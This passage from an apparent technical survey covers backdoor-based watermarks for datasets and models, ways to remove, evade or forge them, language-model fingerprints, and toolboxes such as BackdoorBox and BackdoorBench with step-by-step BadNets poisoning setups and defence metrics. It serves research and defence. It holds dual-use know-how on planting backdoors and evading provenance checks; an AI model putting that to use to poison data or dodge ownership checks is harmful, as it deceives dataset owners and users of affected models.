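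On CIFAR-10, a marked model correctly classified 90.45% of the restyled images, compared with 13% for an unmarked model. On Tiny ImageNet, the rates were 58.06% and 6%. The owner's test compares the probability of the correct label on each image before and after restyling. The average gap on CIFAR-10 was 0.04 for the marked model and 0.80 for the unmarked one, so in this test a small gap is a sign of copying.

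Guo and colleagues measured harm as the share of verification images that the marked model misclassifies. The table gives their results at a 10% marking rate.

| Mark | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Harm, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, Tiny ImageNet | Harm, Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 91.54% | 1.00 | 60.02% | 1.00 |
| UBW-P | 91.47% | 0.85 | 56.14% | 0.84 |
| UBW-C | 86.32% | 0.89 | 51.79% | 0.81 |
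| Domain watermark | 90.86% | 0.10 | 59.10% | 0.42 |

The marked Tiny ImageNet model misclassified 42% of the restyled images, but an unmarked model would have misclassified about 94%, so the mark improved accuracy on them. This answers the objection about honest users well. However, the test relies on unmarked models failing on these images. A company that trained on very varied images might build a model that handles them well without having seen the dataset, and the test could then wrongly indicate that the company had used it.

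Other marks also try to avoid causing errors. Radioactive data, described in the survey *Dataset Ownership in the Era of Large Language Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), slightly shifts the features of some training images, and the owner looks for a statistical trace in the trained model. In *HoneyImage*, Zhu, Han and Yang (2025) choose images that are hard for a stand-in model and alter them slightly to make them harder. A network trained on these images should fit them much better than one that wasn't. Zhu and colleagues report reliable verification on four image collections with little loss of accuracy.

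An owner can also test for copying without changing the data. Networks tend to be more confident on images from their training set, and some methods look for this difference across many examples. These methods work even after the dataset has been published, but Zhu, Han and Yang warn that they often flag models that weren't trained on the dataset and miss models that were.

### Fine-tuning, pruning and retraining

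A thief can try to remove a mark with any of the repair methods from earlier sections, and even an honest customer may weaken it by fine-tuning the model. Papers that propose these marks generally report good resistance. For DVBW, the success rate stayed above 60% on every dataset after fine-tuning, which is enough to verify ownership. However, the fine-tuning changed only the last layers, so it was a mild test. Pruning removed the mark only when it also ruined clean accuracy. Anti-backdoor learning found the marked images in both image datasets, but not the marked texts or graphs.

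Adi and colleagues found that their mark survived fine-tuning of all layers if the owner had included the secret images from the start of training. Adding the images to a finished model gave a weaker mark. Retraining the model for a new task damaged the mark more. A marked ImageNet model retrained for CIFAR-10 gave the planted label to 24% of the secret images, compared with 0% for an unmarked ImageNet model. To measure this, they put the original output layer back on the network, which an owner who can only query the model can't do.

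Ngo, Heng and colleagues (2025), in *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks*, compared five ways of marking a model, including Adi and colleagues' method. They planted 200 secret images in networks trained on CIFAR-10, then fine-tuned all layers on clean images they had held back. All five marks weakened, and none was consistently the most durable. Marks that gave every secret image the same label usually lasted better than those with varied labels.

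They also found that retraining a fine-tuned model on its original clean data, without the secret images, often restored the mark, in some cases to a 100% response. This worked best when the fine-tuning had been gentle and the secret images were unrelated to the task, such as house numbers in a classifier of animals and vehicles. The recovery may have the same cause as the return of repaired backdoors, since gentle fine-tuning leaves the weights close to their original values. An owner could use this method against a service that lets customers fine-tune its model, or ask a neutral expert to do the retraining.

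### Copying what a model knows without copying the mark

A thief can discard the stolen weights and use distillation, which trains a new network to imitate the stolen model's answers. The new network may learn the useful knowledge without the secret response. Ngo and colleagues found that marks sometimes survived when the new network learned from the original training images. A method designed to tie the mark to the normal task kept a success rate of 65% to 69% for three of the four kinds of secret image. Retraining these copies on the original data didn't strengthen their marks.

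Zhu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Evading Data Provenance in Deep Neural Networks*, tested a stronger form of evasion on eleven ways of proving that a model used a dataset, including BadNets, UBW, Narcissus, the domain watermark, radioactive data and two methods that leave the data unchanged. All eleven identified a model trained directly on the protected data. The researchers then had a second network learn from that model using unrelated images, with extra steps to filter out suspicious behaviour. None of the eleven reached its threshold on the second network. Accuracy fell by about one point or less on CIFAR-10 and up to about three on Tiny ImageNet.

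Existing backdoor defences were less reliable at removing marks. Neural attention distillation, for instance, cut the BadNets mark to 3% but left the Narcissus mark at 75%. Owners who had tested their marks only against such defences could have overestimated their protection.

An owner might respond by designing a mark to survive distillation. Zhu and colleagues tried this, even letting the owner control how the first model was trained. The strongest version worked on 94% of images in the distilled network, but also on 93% in a network that had never been exposed to the marked data, because the trigger had become an adversarial pattern that fools models in general. The usual threshold for this kind of mark is 30%, so the test would also have wrongly flagged the unexposed network.

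A negative result is therefore weak evidence that a model is innocent.

### False claims of ownership

Dishonest claimants can exploit the same adversarial patterns. *Forging the Unforgeable* (2024), which examines counterfeit dataset marks, describes verification as a function of the suspect model, the trigger and the target label. Verification succeeds if the model responds to the trigger, but this does not show who chose the trigger or when.

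A forger could take someone else's model, search for a pattern that pushes most images towards one label, and claim this pattern as their secret mark. If the model already has an owner's mark, the forger could instead try to reconstruct its trigger with a method like Neural Cleanse. Either way, the t-test could seem to support the forger's claim.

The owner could block both tricks by making a dated commitment to the trigger, the target label and the list of marked examples before releasing the data. A forger who started from the finished model would have no commitment from before the release, and the real owner could also show the marked examples in the published dataset.

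But a date alone isn't enough, because some adversarial patterns work on models that their designer has never seen, as the distillation experiment showed. A forger could register one in advance and later claim a model that responds to it. Adi and colleagues' random labels make this much harder, because one general pattern can't produce 100 unrelated answers. For a mark with a single target label, a judge should also test the trigger on models that certainly weren't trained on the data, and reject the claim if they respond too.

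### Certified marks

Certification can make it harder for a thief to dispute that a mark survives changes to the model. Bansal and colleagues' method, one of those that Ngo and colleagues tested, trains the mark with random noise added to the network's weights. A proof then guarantees that the mark survives any change to the weights smaller than a certain distance, much as randomised smoothing protects a prediction against small changes to the data.

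This mark, like the others, weakened under fine-tuning. That doesn't contradict the proof, because fine-tuning can move the weights further than the certified distance. Distillation produces a new set of weights, so the guarantee does not cover it. The certificate also concerns only removal of the mark, and does not limit how often an independently trained model would pass the test.

To limit false accusations, an owner can compare the suspect model with models known to be independent. Suppose the owner trains 99 models without the marked data, and the suspect responds to the trigger more strongly than any of them. If the suspect were another independent model of the same kind, it would have a 1% chance of ranking first out of the 100. This test requires comparison models that resemble the suspect, but the owner usually doesn't know how the suspect was built.

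### Marks and fingerprints in language models

The owner of a language model can train it to answer a secret prompt with a fixed, meaningless reply. This is often called a fingerprint, although some researchers use that word only for traces that nobody planted. The reply can be so unlikely that a few queries are enough to identify a copy of the model. If the reply is five words drawn at random from a list of 10,000, an unrelated model would have one chance in 10²⁰ of producing it.

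Earlier results on language-model backdoors suggest that such a fingerprint could be durable but easy to suppress. In Bouger and colleagues' experiments, fixed-sentence backdoors largely survived when other kinds were removed, but CleanGen would probably replace the tokens of a meaningless reply. A thief could also block unusual prompts or replies.

Text datasets can carry marks too. In the DVBW experiments, a secret word or sentence in film reviews raised the probability of the target label by at least 0.86 on average. The survey by Li, Wang and colleagues mentions similar marks for audio and program code, but notes that most of the research has been on images. The test used for classifiers doesn't carry over directly to a chatbot, which may have been trained on the marked reviews without learning to predict their labels.

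### What a positive test proves

The p-values in this field are often extremely small, and it is easy to read too much into them. The 100 query pairs in a test all come from one model, so a small p-value shows that this model responds to the trigger and that other images would give a similar result. The test doesn't measure how often independent models respond in the same way. A model that was never trained on the data but has a natural weakness to the trigger could also score t = 18. Zhu and colleagues therefore go too far when they equate a p-value below 0.01 with 99% confidence that somebody trained on the data without permission.

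The number of independent models in an experiment is more informative than the number of queries, but it is usually small. As with screening for rare triggers, if owners test many products and few of those products used the data, even a low error rate could produce more false accusations than correct ones.

To accuse a company based on its model's response to the trigger, the owner also has to show that the secret existed before the model did and that the response came from the marked data. The second point can be difficult to show with a public dataset, because the company may have bought a collection that somebody else had copied from it, or distilled a model that somebody else had trained on it. A rival who knew the trigger could even have secretly added marked images to the company's data. A mark also can't show whether the company had permission to use the dataset, which depends on the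 licence and any contract.

Adi and colleagues designed their protocol with a judge in mind, but none of the papers discussed here describes a court accepting a planted response as proof. Zhu, Han and Yang mention a dispute over training data in which Getty Images has accused Stability AI of training its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on more than 12 million of Getty's pictures. Stable Diffusion produces images rather than labels, so none of the classifier tests above would work on it without changes.

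## The toolboxes and how an experiment is run in them

Neural attention distillation and other repairs scored very differently from one paper to the next, and it is hard to tell why because each team ran its own code. A toolbox collects many attacks and defences in one code base, so a researcher can change one part of an experiment and keep the rest the same.

Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) described this problem in *TROJANZOO*, which introduced what they believed was the first open-source platform of its kind. Two attacks they wanted to compare had been tested on different datasets and networks, with triggers that differed in shape, size and transparency, so nobody could tell from the results which attack was stronger.

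### Five toolboxes compared

BackdoorBox, BackdoorBench, TrojanZoo and Backdoor Toolbox are mainly for image classifiers, while Backdoor Pony also handles text, audio and graphs. OpenBackdoor and BackdoorLLM cover language models, and the TrojAI programme tested detectors on its own models. The figures for Backdoor Toolbox come from *Backdoor Pony* (Mercier, Smolin and colleagues, 2023), and a dash marks what that comparison omits. The counts have dates because the repositories keep changing.

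| Toolbox | Data | Attacks | Defences | Code design | Stored models | Latest dated sign of upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BackdoorBox | images | 13 (Feb 2023), 14 (Nov 2025) | 10 (Feb 2023), 11 (Nov 2025) | shared base classes, run from Python scripts | saves the user's own | code change, about March 2025 |
| BackdoorBench | images | 8 (2022), 20 (July 2024), 16 (Nov 2025) | 9 (2022), 32 (July 2024), 28 (Nov 2025) | separate modules, run from the command line | backdoored models and data to download | journal paper, August 2025 |
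| TrojanZoo | images | 12 (Dec 2020), 8 (2022) | 15 (Dec 2020), 14 (2022) | layered base classes that users extend | saves the user's own | code change, August 2024 |
| Backdoor Toolbox | images | 13 (March 2023) | 10 (March 2023) | – | – | – |
| Backdoor Pony | images, text, audio, graphs | 6 (March 2023) | 5 (March 2023) | web page connected to a server | reuses networks trained at default settings | version 2, March 2023 |

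Some of these counts are uncertain. The 2023 paper on BackdoorBox includes DBD, Spectral Signatures and CutMix (which pastes pieces of training images into one another) among its ten defences, but in November 2025 Li and colleagues still listed all three on the project page as under development. Mercier and colleagues counted seven defences in 2023, which matches the paper's total without these three.

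BackdoorBench has a similar gap between its paper and its project page. Wu and colleagues report 20 attacks and 32 defences in the journal version of August 2025, but the project page listed 16 and 28 three months later. The four missing attacks include TaCT and Adap-Blend, both designed to evade detectors. Someone who tested a new detector only on the listed attacks would miss two of the hardest cases.

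The dates in the last column don't prove that anyone has abandoned a toolbox, and there is no date for Backdoor Toolbox. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, recorded 14 open issues for TrojanZoo in November 2024 and did not list it as archived. Li and colleagues were still changing BackdoorBox in early 2025.

The installation instructions for BackdoorBox and BackdoorBench both use Python 3.8, which stopped receiving security fixes in 2024. TrojanZoo needs Python 3.11 or later, so it has to run in a separate environment.

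Users are meant to build on TrojanZoo's code. To add an attack, they write a class that extends the toolbox's general "attack" class and register it under a name. The toolbox includes an attack that adds a trigger-detecting module to the network, a type that BackdoorBox does not include. The version of the paper published in 2022, *TrojanZoo*, covers fewer attacks and defences than the preprint. Using the preprint's larger set, Pang and colleagues found that most defences failed against adaptive attacks, but that combining different kinds, such as model inspection and input filtering, helped considerably.

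Backdoor Toolbox looks well suited to testing dataset filters. Its attacks include TaCT and the adaptive attacks of Qi and colleagues, and its defences include Activation Clustering, Spectral Signatures, SCAn and SPECTRE.

Backdoor Pony is for people who don't want to write code. The user chooses a dataset, an attack and, optionally, a defence by clicking, and can type several values for any setting of the attack or defence. Every combination of values is run, so three poisoning rates and two target labels would give six runs. The user can then download a file that records the settings.

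Mercier and colleagues' toolbox has few methods and no defence for graphs. They left out the Blended attack because they consider its performance very similar to BadNets'. That is a poor reason in a tool that also tests defences, because some defences, such as Spectral Signatures, can catch far fewer Blended images than BadNets images.

BackdoorMBTI, a newer toolkit by Yu and colleagues (2024), covers images, text and audio. They say BackdoorBench has some support for text, although the BackdoorBench project page lists only image datasets. They also describe TrojanZoo as difficult to extend to other kinds of data.

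### BadNets in BackdoorBox

The BadNets example that Li and colleagues supply with BackdoorBox puts a white square of 3 × 3 pixels in the bottom right corner of CIFAR-10 images. The experiment runs as follows:

1. Load the clean training and test images. BackdoorBox accepts MNIST, CIFAR-10 or a local folder of images sorted by class.
2. Define the trigger with two grids of 32 × 32 numbers. The pattern p gives the colour of each trigger pixel, and the weight w sets how strongly it replaces the original. In the corner, p is 255 (white) and w is 1. Elsewhere both are 0.
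3. Set the target label, the poisoning rate and the network. The example uses label 1 ("automobile"), 5% and an 18-layer ResNet.
4. Call the function `get_poisoned_dataset`, which returns a poisoned training set and a triggered test set.
5. Train for 200 passes in batches of 128. The learning rate starts at 0.1 and falls to a tenth of its value after 150 passes and again after 180.
6. Measure clean accuracy on the ordinary test images and the ASR on the triggered ones.
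7. Apply a defence and measure both again.

The two grids combine in the same way as the mask and pattern of the Input-Aware attack, so a weight of 0.2 over the whole image would give the Blended attack. However, the Blended example on the project page applies this weight only to a 3 × 3 corner of a 224 × 224 image, which is nine of 50,176 pixels, so it tests a very faint BadNets patch. To reproduce the original Blended attack, a user has to supply a full-sized pattern.

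Step 6 needs a baseline network trained on the clean data, which the training schedule's `benign_training` option provides. Comparing it with the backdoored network shows how much the backdoor reduces accuracy. For the ASR, the user should choose the metric `ASR_NoTarget`, which leaves out test images that already belong to the target class.

The project page uses ShrinkPad as its example of a defence. ShrinkPad shrinks every incoming image slightly and pads it back to full size, on the assumption that a backdoor stops working if the trigger differs from the one in the training images. With the example's setting of 4, an image shrinks from 32 pixels to 28, which makes the square trigger about 2.6 pixels wide and usually moves it. The defender needs no clean images and no access to the weights.

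PhysicalBA, another attack in the toolbox, breaks this assumption. During training it randomly shifts, rotates and recolours triggered images, and in the supplied example it also scales them to between 80% and 90% of their size. ShrinkPad scales images to 28/32, or 87.5%, which is within that range, so a network trained this way should still recognise the trigger.

To test a repair instead, the user applies a defence such as fine-tuning to the backdoored model and gets a new model back. BackdoorBox's supplied example fine-tunes all layers for ten passes at a learning rate of 0.001. The user provides the clean images and chooses how many to use.

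### Where the trigger enters the image transformations

Training code usually flips some images at random, crops them and rescales the pixel values before the network sees them. BackdoorBox adds the trigger as one more transformation, which the user can put anywhere in the sequence, with separate settings for training and testing. According to Li and colleagues, most other code adds the trigger only at the end.

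The position makes a big difference with random cropping. A common method for CIFAR-10 adds a border of four pixels on every side and cuts out a random region of 32 × 32. There are 81 possible cuts. If the white square is already in the corner of the image, the outcomes are:

| What remains of the 3 × 3 square | Number of cuts |
|---|---|
| all of it, in the original place | 1 |
| all of it, in a different place | 24 |
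| part of it | 24 |
| nothing | 32 |

The poisoned image therefore shows no trigger about 40% of the time. If the code adds the square after cropping, every poisoned image shows the whole square in the same place, which makes the backdoor easier to learn.

A data supplier can only alter the stored images, so an experiment on a poison-only attack should add the trigger before the random transformations. Adding it after them requires control over the training code, which a data supplier doesn't have. This could raise the ASR, especially when there are few poisoned images. It could also make a defence such as ShrinkPad look better than it is, because a network trained with the square only in the corner may not respond once ShrinkPad has moved it, even though a network trained with the square in many places might.

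The same care is needed at test time. If an attacker puts a sticker on a road sign, the trigger is already in the photograph when the car's software resizes it. An attacker who edits an image file has to store whole-number pixel values, so rounding can erase a change of less than half a step. An experiment that adds such a faint trigger to the rescaled decimal values would not reproduce this loss.

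### Why learned triggers need a different order

In the BadNets example, the poisoned dataset exists before training starts. For training-controlled attacks such as Input-Aware and PhysicalBA, the user must train first and call `get_poisoned_dataset` afterwards, because the poisoned images may change during training.

If the triggered test images for Input-Aware were saved before training, they would contain patterns from an untrained generator. The finished classifier responds to different patterns, so the measured ASR could be very low even though the attack had worked.

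The order also affects which defences make sense. A filter such as Spectral Signatures examines a fixed dataset before final training, but under an attack like Input-Aware, no fixed set of poisoned images exists at that point. An experimenter can run the filter on images from the finished generator, but this tests the case where the attacker first trained a model and then published data made with it.

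### The same experiment in BackdoorBench

Wu and colleagues divided BackdoorBench into modules for input, attack, defence, evaluation and analysis. The input module supplies clean data and networks. The attack module saves its results to a folder, and the defence module reads them from there, so one attack can serve many defences. With the scripts on the project page, the BadNets experiment has these steps:

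1. Generate the trigger image, here a white square of 3 × 3 pixels at the bottom right.
2. Run the BadNets script with a settings file for CIFAR-10, the trigger image and a name for the results folder. Values typed on the command line can replace those in the file. To match the BackdoorBox example, the user should set label 1 and a rate of 5% explicitly.
3. Find the backdoored model and the poisoned data in the results folder, in a file named `attack_result.pt`.
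4. Run a defence script and give it the name of that folder.
5. Compare the scores before and after the defence, and run analysis scripts on either model.

BackdoorBench doesn't include ShrinkPad, so an exact comparison needs a defence that both toolboxes have, such as fine-tuning, NAD or ABL. The project page uses ABL. The saved file works for all three. Fine-tuning and NAD repair the model in the file, while ABL trains a new one on the poisoned data in the file.

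To add a poison-only attack, a user writes a function that takes an image and returns it with the trigger added. The toolbox then selects the images and changes their labels. Some triggers take a long time to compute, so the user has to make them before running the attack scripts. Users can download ready-made files for ISSBA, the smooth frequency trigger and the label-consistent attack.

The analysis module had 18 tools in 2024 and 23 by August 2025. One draws a two-dimensional map of the feature space, in which poisoned images may form a separate cluster. Others highlight the parts of an image that influenced the prediction, or measure how much the trigger changes each neuron's output. Tajalli and colleagues used this change, called the channel response, to compare the stealth of different attacks.

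Wu and colleagues wanted code that academics could learn quickly, so they used fewer layers of classes than TrojanZoo has. They also left out methods that had too many settings or whose results varied too much between identical runs. Leaving these out makes the toolbox more dependable, but it probably also makes backdoor research look easier to reproduce than it is.

BackdoorBench also has a public leaderboard of results for pairs of attacks and defences. The main experiments used 12 of the 20 attacks and 16 of the 32 defences, with four datasets, four networks and five poisoning rates. These settings give 15,360 possible combinations, but the reported total is 11,492, so some may be missing from the leaderboard.

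Users can download the model and poisoned data for the leaderboard results by choosing a dataset, network, attack, defence and poisoning rate. This saves days of training and lets two teams test their defences on the same backdoored network. However, relying on one downloaded model can hide how much an attack varies between training runs. WaNet's ASR, for example, depends heavily on the random seed, so a defence that succeeds on one WaNet model might do worse on another.

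Companies should check the licences before using any of this code. BackdoorBench allows only non-commercial use, while BackdoorBox and TrojanZoo use versions of the GPL, which allows commercial use under certain conditions.

### Scoring a defence

A low ASR after a defence means that triggered images no longer receive the target label, but the network may still get them wrong. Robust accuracy (R-Acc) measures how many get the correct label:

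R-Acc = Pr[ f(T(x)) = y, given that y ≠ t ]

An image can't receive both the target label and its correct label, so

ASR + R-Acc ≤ 1

The remainder is the share of triggered images that receive some third label. Robust accuracy would therefore help detect an unlearning method that only moves the backdoor to another class. It should be compared with the network's clean accuracy. An ordinary 18-layer ResNet has a clean accuracy below 60% on Tiny ImageNet, so a repair should not be expected to bring its robust accuracy close to 100%.

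The defence effectiveness rating (DER), from the FT-SAM paper, combines the fall in ASR with the loss of clean accuracy:

DER = [ max(0, ASR_before − ASR_after) − max(0, C-Acc_before − C-Acc_after) + 1 ] / 2

C-Acc is clean accuracy, and all values are fractions between 0 and 1. Suppose a defence lowers the ASR from 95% to 5% and clean accuracy from 93% to 91%. Then

DER = (0.90 − 0.02 + 1) / 2 = 0.94

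A defence that changes nothing has a DER of 0.5, and so does one that raises the ASR without lowering clean accuracy, because the formula counts a rise in ASR as zero. The score also depends on the attack's initial ASR. If that was only 20%, a perfect defence scores 0.6. Weak attacks therefore lower a defence's average DER, even if it stops them all.

DER also weights one point of ASR the same as one point of accuracy. A defence that removes the backdoor completely but lowers accuracy from 93% to 83% scores 0.925, the same as one that leaves an ASR of 8% and an accuracy of 91%. The operator of a photo library would probably prefer the second defence, and the operator of a security gate might prefer the first, so a paper should report ASR and clean accuracy alongside DER.

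Wu and colleagues added the robust improvement rate (RIR), which replaces the fall in ASR with the rise in robust accuracy:

RIR = [ max(0, R-Acc_after − R-Acc_before) − max(0, C-Acc_before − C-Acc_after) + 1 ] / 2

In the example with a DER of 0.94, suppose robust accuracy rises from 4% to 86%. The RIR is then (0.82 − 0.02 + 1) / 2 = 0.90. If robust accuracy rises only to 30%, because most triggered images now receive a label that is neither the correct one nor the attacker's target, the RIR is 0.62, while the DER is still 0.94.

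One of TrojanZoo's other measures is the average confidence that the network gives to the target label when an attack succeeds. Of two attacks with an ASR of 95%, for example, one may produce the target label with 99% confidence and the other with 55%. The second might fail more easily after a small change to the image.

### What to fix and record

BackdoorBench promises high reproducibility on its website because it supplies the code, settings, trained models and scripts behind the leaderboard. Someone who runs a new experiment has to record the equivalent information. At a minimum, this means:

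- **The random seed.** It affects the network's starting weights, the order of the training images and, usually, which images the attacker poisons. BackdoorBox has an option called `deterministic` for repeatable runs. A fixed seed lets others repeat one result, but only several seeds show how much the result varies.
- **The training schedule.** BackdoorBox's BadNets example trains a new network for 200 passes at an initial learning rate of 0.1. TrojanZoo's example starts from a clean trained network and continues for 50 passes at 0.01. Pang and colleagues found that training from scratch seemed to produce more effective backdoors, so the two examples may give different results under the same name.
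- **The poisoning rate.** The number of poisoned images and the way they were chosen should accompany it, along with the target label, the trigger and its place among the transformations.
- **The clean-data budget.** In BackdoorBench, fine-tuning, fine-pruning, NAD and Neural Cleanse all receive 5% of the training data. That is 250 images per class on CIFAR-10 but only 25 on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, so an equal percentage doesn't give the defender equal help.
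- **The software version.** An older guide to BackdoorBench has only eight attacks and nine defences, and its BadNets script has a different name from the current one. Its list of required packages even gives two versions of PyTorch, the library that runs the networks. BackdoorBox had published no numbered releases by November 2025, so its users should record the identifier of the exact code revision.

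TrojanZoo reads its settings from the package, the user's home folder, the current project, an optional extra file and the command line, in that order, and each source overrides the ones before it. Two people can therefore type the same command and run different experiments if their other settings differ. TrojanZoo does not save results unless the user adds an option to save them.

### Diffusion models and federated learning

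These toolboxes mostly assume a classifier that one party trains in one place. BackdoorDM is a benchmark for diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. A diffusion model doesn't choose a label, so "attack success" needs a different definition. For example, the attacker may want one particular picture whenever the trigger is present, or a certain object in every picture. Clean accuracy has no direct equivalent either, so experimenters have to measure the quality of images generated without the trigger.

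BackDFL and BVBench are benchmarks for federated learning, in which many participants train a model together without pooling their data. Wu and colleagues describe the usual attacker in this setting as someone who controls only some of the participants. The attacker can alter those participants' data and influence the models they train, but the other participants keep contributing clean updates. An experiment therefore also has to specify the number of malicious participants, how often they take part and how the system combines everyone's updates. A poisoning rate for the whole dataset doesn't capture these settings, because the same 2,500 poisoned images could belong to one participant or be spread over a hundred.

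## How far toolbox comparisons can be trusted

The shared code in a toolbox removes many accidental differences between experiments, but a bad setting in that code affects everyone who uses it.

### BackdoorBench's 11,492 evaluations

Wu and colleagues got their 11,492 results from only 12 of BackdoorBench's 20 attacks and 16 of its 32 defences, so a researcher who finds a defence in the toolbox can't assume that anyone has compared it with the others.

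With an 18-layer ResNet and a 5% poisoning rate, most defences weakened the backdoor without lowering clean accuracy much, but they were less successful at restoring the correct labels. The share of triggered images that received neither the target label nor the correct one was smallest on CIFAR-10, then rose through GTSRB and CIFAR-100 to Tiny ImageNet. The number of classes increases in the same order, and Tiny ImageNet, with 200, has the most wrong labels available.

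Wu and colleagues also scored each attack-defence pair by DER, which combines the fall in ASR with the loss of clean accuracy. Most defences scored well against BadNets and badly against Blended on all four datasets, although both attacks date from 2017.

Later experiments confirm that Blended is hard to remove. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026), an audit of BackdoorBench's accuracy figures, used BackdoorBench's code to plant the Blended backdoor in eight networks. None of fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD brought the attack success rate down to 5% in any of these networks, but each did so in all 11 networks with a BadNets backdoor.

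Measurements by Wu and colleagues suggest one reason. They estimated that when the weights change slightly, the error on triggered images rises very steeply for BadNets but gently for several other attacks that, like Blended, use the same trigger on every image. A small change to the weights may therefore break a BadNets backdoor but not a Blended one. They saw this difficulty when they varied NAD's settings, as strong attention matching severely lowered clean accuracy and weak matching left the Blended backdoor in place.

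Most defences also scored much lower on Tiny ImageNet than on the other three datasets. Wu and colleagues conclude that researchers should test on larger datasets, but they don't isolate the cause of the lower scores. The small number of clean images per class can't fully explain them, because defences get equally few on CIFAR-100.

### What defence papers usually test

Abad and colleagues examined the experiments in 183 defence papers from 2018 to 2025, nearly all from nine leading AI and security conferences. They write in their conclusion that 73% of defences were tested only on MNIST or CIFAR-10. Their introduction gives almost the same figure without "only", which fits better with their finding that most papers used three datasets. Only about 20% of papers used the full ImageNet.

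In Abad and colleagues' count, about 58% of papers considered an adaptive attack, with a higher share at security conferences (67%) than at AI conferences (55%). They also write that such tests almost never happen, which contradicts this count. About 5% of papers reported running time, so a reader usually can't tell whether a defence is practical on a large dataset. Only about 48% of papers from AI conferences and 39% of those from security conferences reported clean accuracy.

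### The same defences on harder data

Abad and colleagues then ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own. They trained three convolutional networks and a vision transformer on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K (the full ImageNet). The attacks were BadNets, Blended, WaNet, Narcissus and AdvDoor, which uses a universal adversarial pattern as its trigger. The poisoning rates were 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20%, with an unpoisoned dataset for comparison. The paper gives both 15 and 16 as the number of defences, but lists 16.

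PDB and NAD did best on the two smaller datasets. On MNIST, they reduced the attack success rates of BadNets, Blended and WaNet to roughly 10% to 18% and kept clean accuracy between 92% and 99%. They also offered the best balance between blocking attacks and preserving clean accuracy on CIFAR-100, although the Narcissus attack was much harder to stop there.

The table gives results at a 5% poisoning rate, averaged over the attacks and networks. Some runs failed, so the averages don't all cover the same experiments. Without poison or a defence, average accuracy was 79.9% on CIFAR-100 and 69.4% on ImageNet-1K.

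| Defence | CIFAR-100: ASR | CIFAR-100: clean accuracy | ImageNet-1K: ASR | ImageNet-1K: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAD | 20.5% | 61.8% | 50.0% | 0.1% |
| PDB | 22.0% | 62.2% | did not finish | did not finish |
| I-BAU | 25.9% | 38.6% | 4.4% | 1.7% |
| CBD | 13.2% | 46.4% | 58.9% | 30.5% |
| Spectral Signatures | 79.6% | 55.0% | 97.7% | 15.5% |
| SCALE-UP | 78.0% | 61.2% | 87.1% | 19.0% |
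| Meta-Sift | 47.5% | 12.2% | 0.5% | 71.1% |

On ImageNet-1K, only Meta-Sift both removed the backdoor and left a usable network. NAD, I-BAU and ABL destroyed accuracy on clean inputs, while Spectral Signatures and SCALE-UP left most of the backdoor in place. PDB and two other defences did not finish within ten hours, and some runs failed because they needed more than 300 gigabytes of memory.

NAD's ASR of 50% on ImageNet-1K has little to do with the backdoor, because the ASR was also 50% when there was no poison. Accuracy was 0.1%, which is what guessing would give with 1,000 classes. An ASR of 50% would result if about half of these ruined networks gave the target label to every image.

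Meta-Sift's success on ImageNet-1K is hard to interpret because it did so badly on CIFAR-100. It selects a small set of images that are probably clean, and on CIFAR-100 these may have been too few to train an accurate network. The ImageNet networks may have needed fewer images because they started from pretrained weights. The undefended vision transformer reached 91% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 82% on ImageNet-1K, which would be difficult without pretraining. The ImageNet result also covers only BadNets, Blended and WaNet, because AdvDoor and Narcissus had an ASR below 2% even without a defence.

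In a separate test, Abad and colleagues ran three detectors, Neural Cleanse, Unicorn and BAN, on ten poisoned models. The detectors generally found successful BadNets and AdvDoor backdoors but missed successful Narcissus ones. They did slightly better on ResNet-18 than on the other networks. Unicorn couldn't process MNIST's greyscale images without changes to its code. Because all ten models were poisoned, the test couldn't measure false alarms, which were Unicorn's main weakness in the comparison by BAN's designers.

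To measure how much results vary by chance, Abad and colleagues ran each defence ten times on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18 and BadNets at a 0.5% poisoning rate. The ASR varied widely for more than half of the defences, although clean accuracy was stable for most. A single run could therefore make a defence look much better or worse than it usually is.

All these experiments used the default settings in each defence's published code. Abad and colleagues consider this the fairest choice but accept that it probably made several defences look worse than they are. Settings chosen for CIFAR-10 may be unsuitable for ImageNet-1K, so a defence that fails there might still work with different settings. The team also tested fewer than a tenth of the defences they had reviewed, and only on images.

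### A learning rate that never falls

Xu and colleagues traced a problem with some of BackdoorBench's accuracy figures to a few lines in the settings files for WaNet, Input-Aware and BppAttack.

The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the weights. Training usually starts with a high rate and lowers it later so that the weights can settle. BackdoorBench trains most backdoored models for 100 passes through the data and lowers the rate gradually. For these three attacks, however, its settings lower the rate only after passes 100, 200, 300 and 400. Those numbers come from the attacks' original code, which trained for 600 to 1,000 passes. BackdoorBench shortened the training to 100 passes but kept the old schedule, so the rate never drops during training.

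The resulting models are undertrained. On the public leaderboard, Xu and colleagues compared the attacks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 at poisoning rates up to 5%. In 30 of 31 combinations of dataset, network and rate, these three attacks had the lowest clean accuracy.

Fine-tuning and NAD then appear to improve weak CIFAR-10 models, because they bring a model to much the same accuracy whatever accuracy it started with. If fine-tuning always ended at 93.5%, a model that started at 91.5% would gain two points, and one that started at 93.7% would lose 0.2. The difference would come entirely from how well each model was trained beforehand.

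To check that the schedule was the cause, Xu and colleagues trained models with WaNet and BadNets under both schedules, using 11 random seeds for each of the four combinations. They also trained a "clean twin" of every model with the same seed and settings but only ten poisoned images out of 50,000, because BackdoorBench doesn't accept a poisoning rate of zero. They counted a twin as clean only if its ASR was below 5%. In a check using twins with no poisoned images, the measured differences between the models and their twins changed by at most 0.35 points.

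They then ran the same defences on the twins. A twin has no backdoor to remove, so any change in its accuracy must be a side effect of the defence. They call this change the "tare", after the container weight you subtract when weighing goods. The table gives the average accuracy loss for fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD, where a negative loss means that accuracy rose.

| Attack settings | Learning rate | Twin's accuracy before the defence | Cost to the twin, in points |
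|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet, as supplied | never falls | 91.50% | −1.84 |
| WaNet, changed | falls | 94.18% | +0.78 |
| BadNets, as supplied | falls | 93.71% | +0.50 |
| BadNets, changed | never falls | 91.09% | −2.08 |

Changing the schedule reversed the result for both attacks. Across all seeds and the three defences, the sign of the difference matched the schedule in 131 of 132 cases. This is strong evidence that the schedule, rather than the attack, produces the apparent gain.

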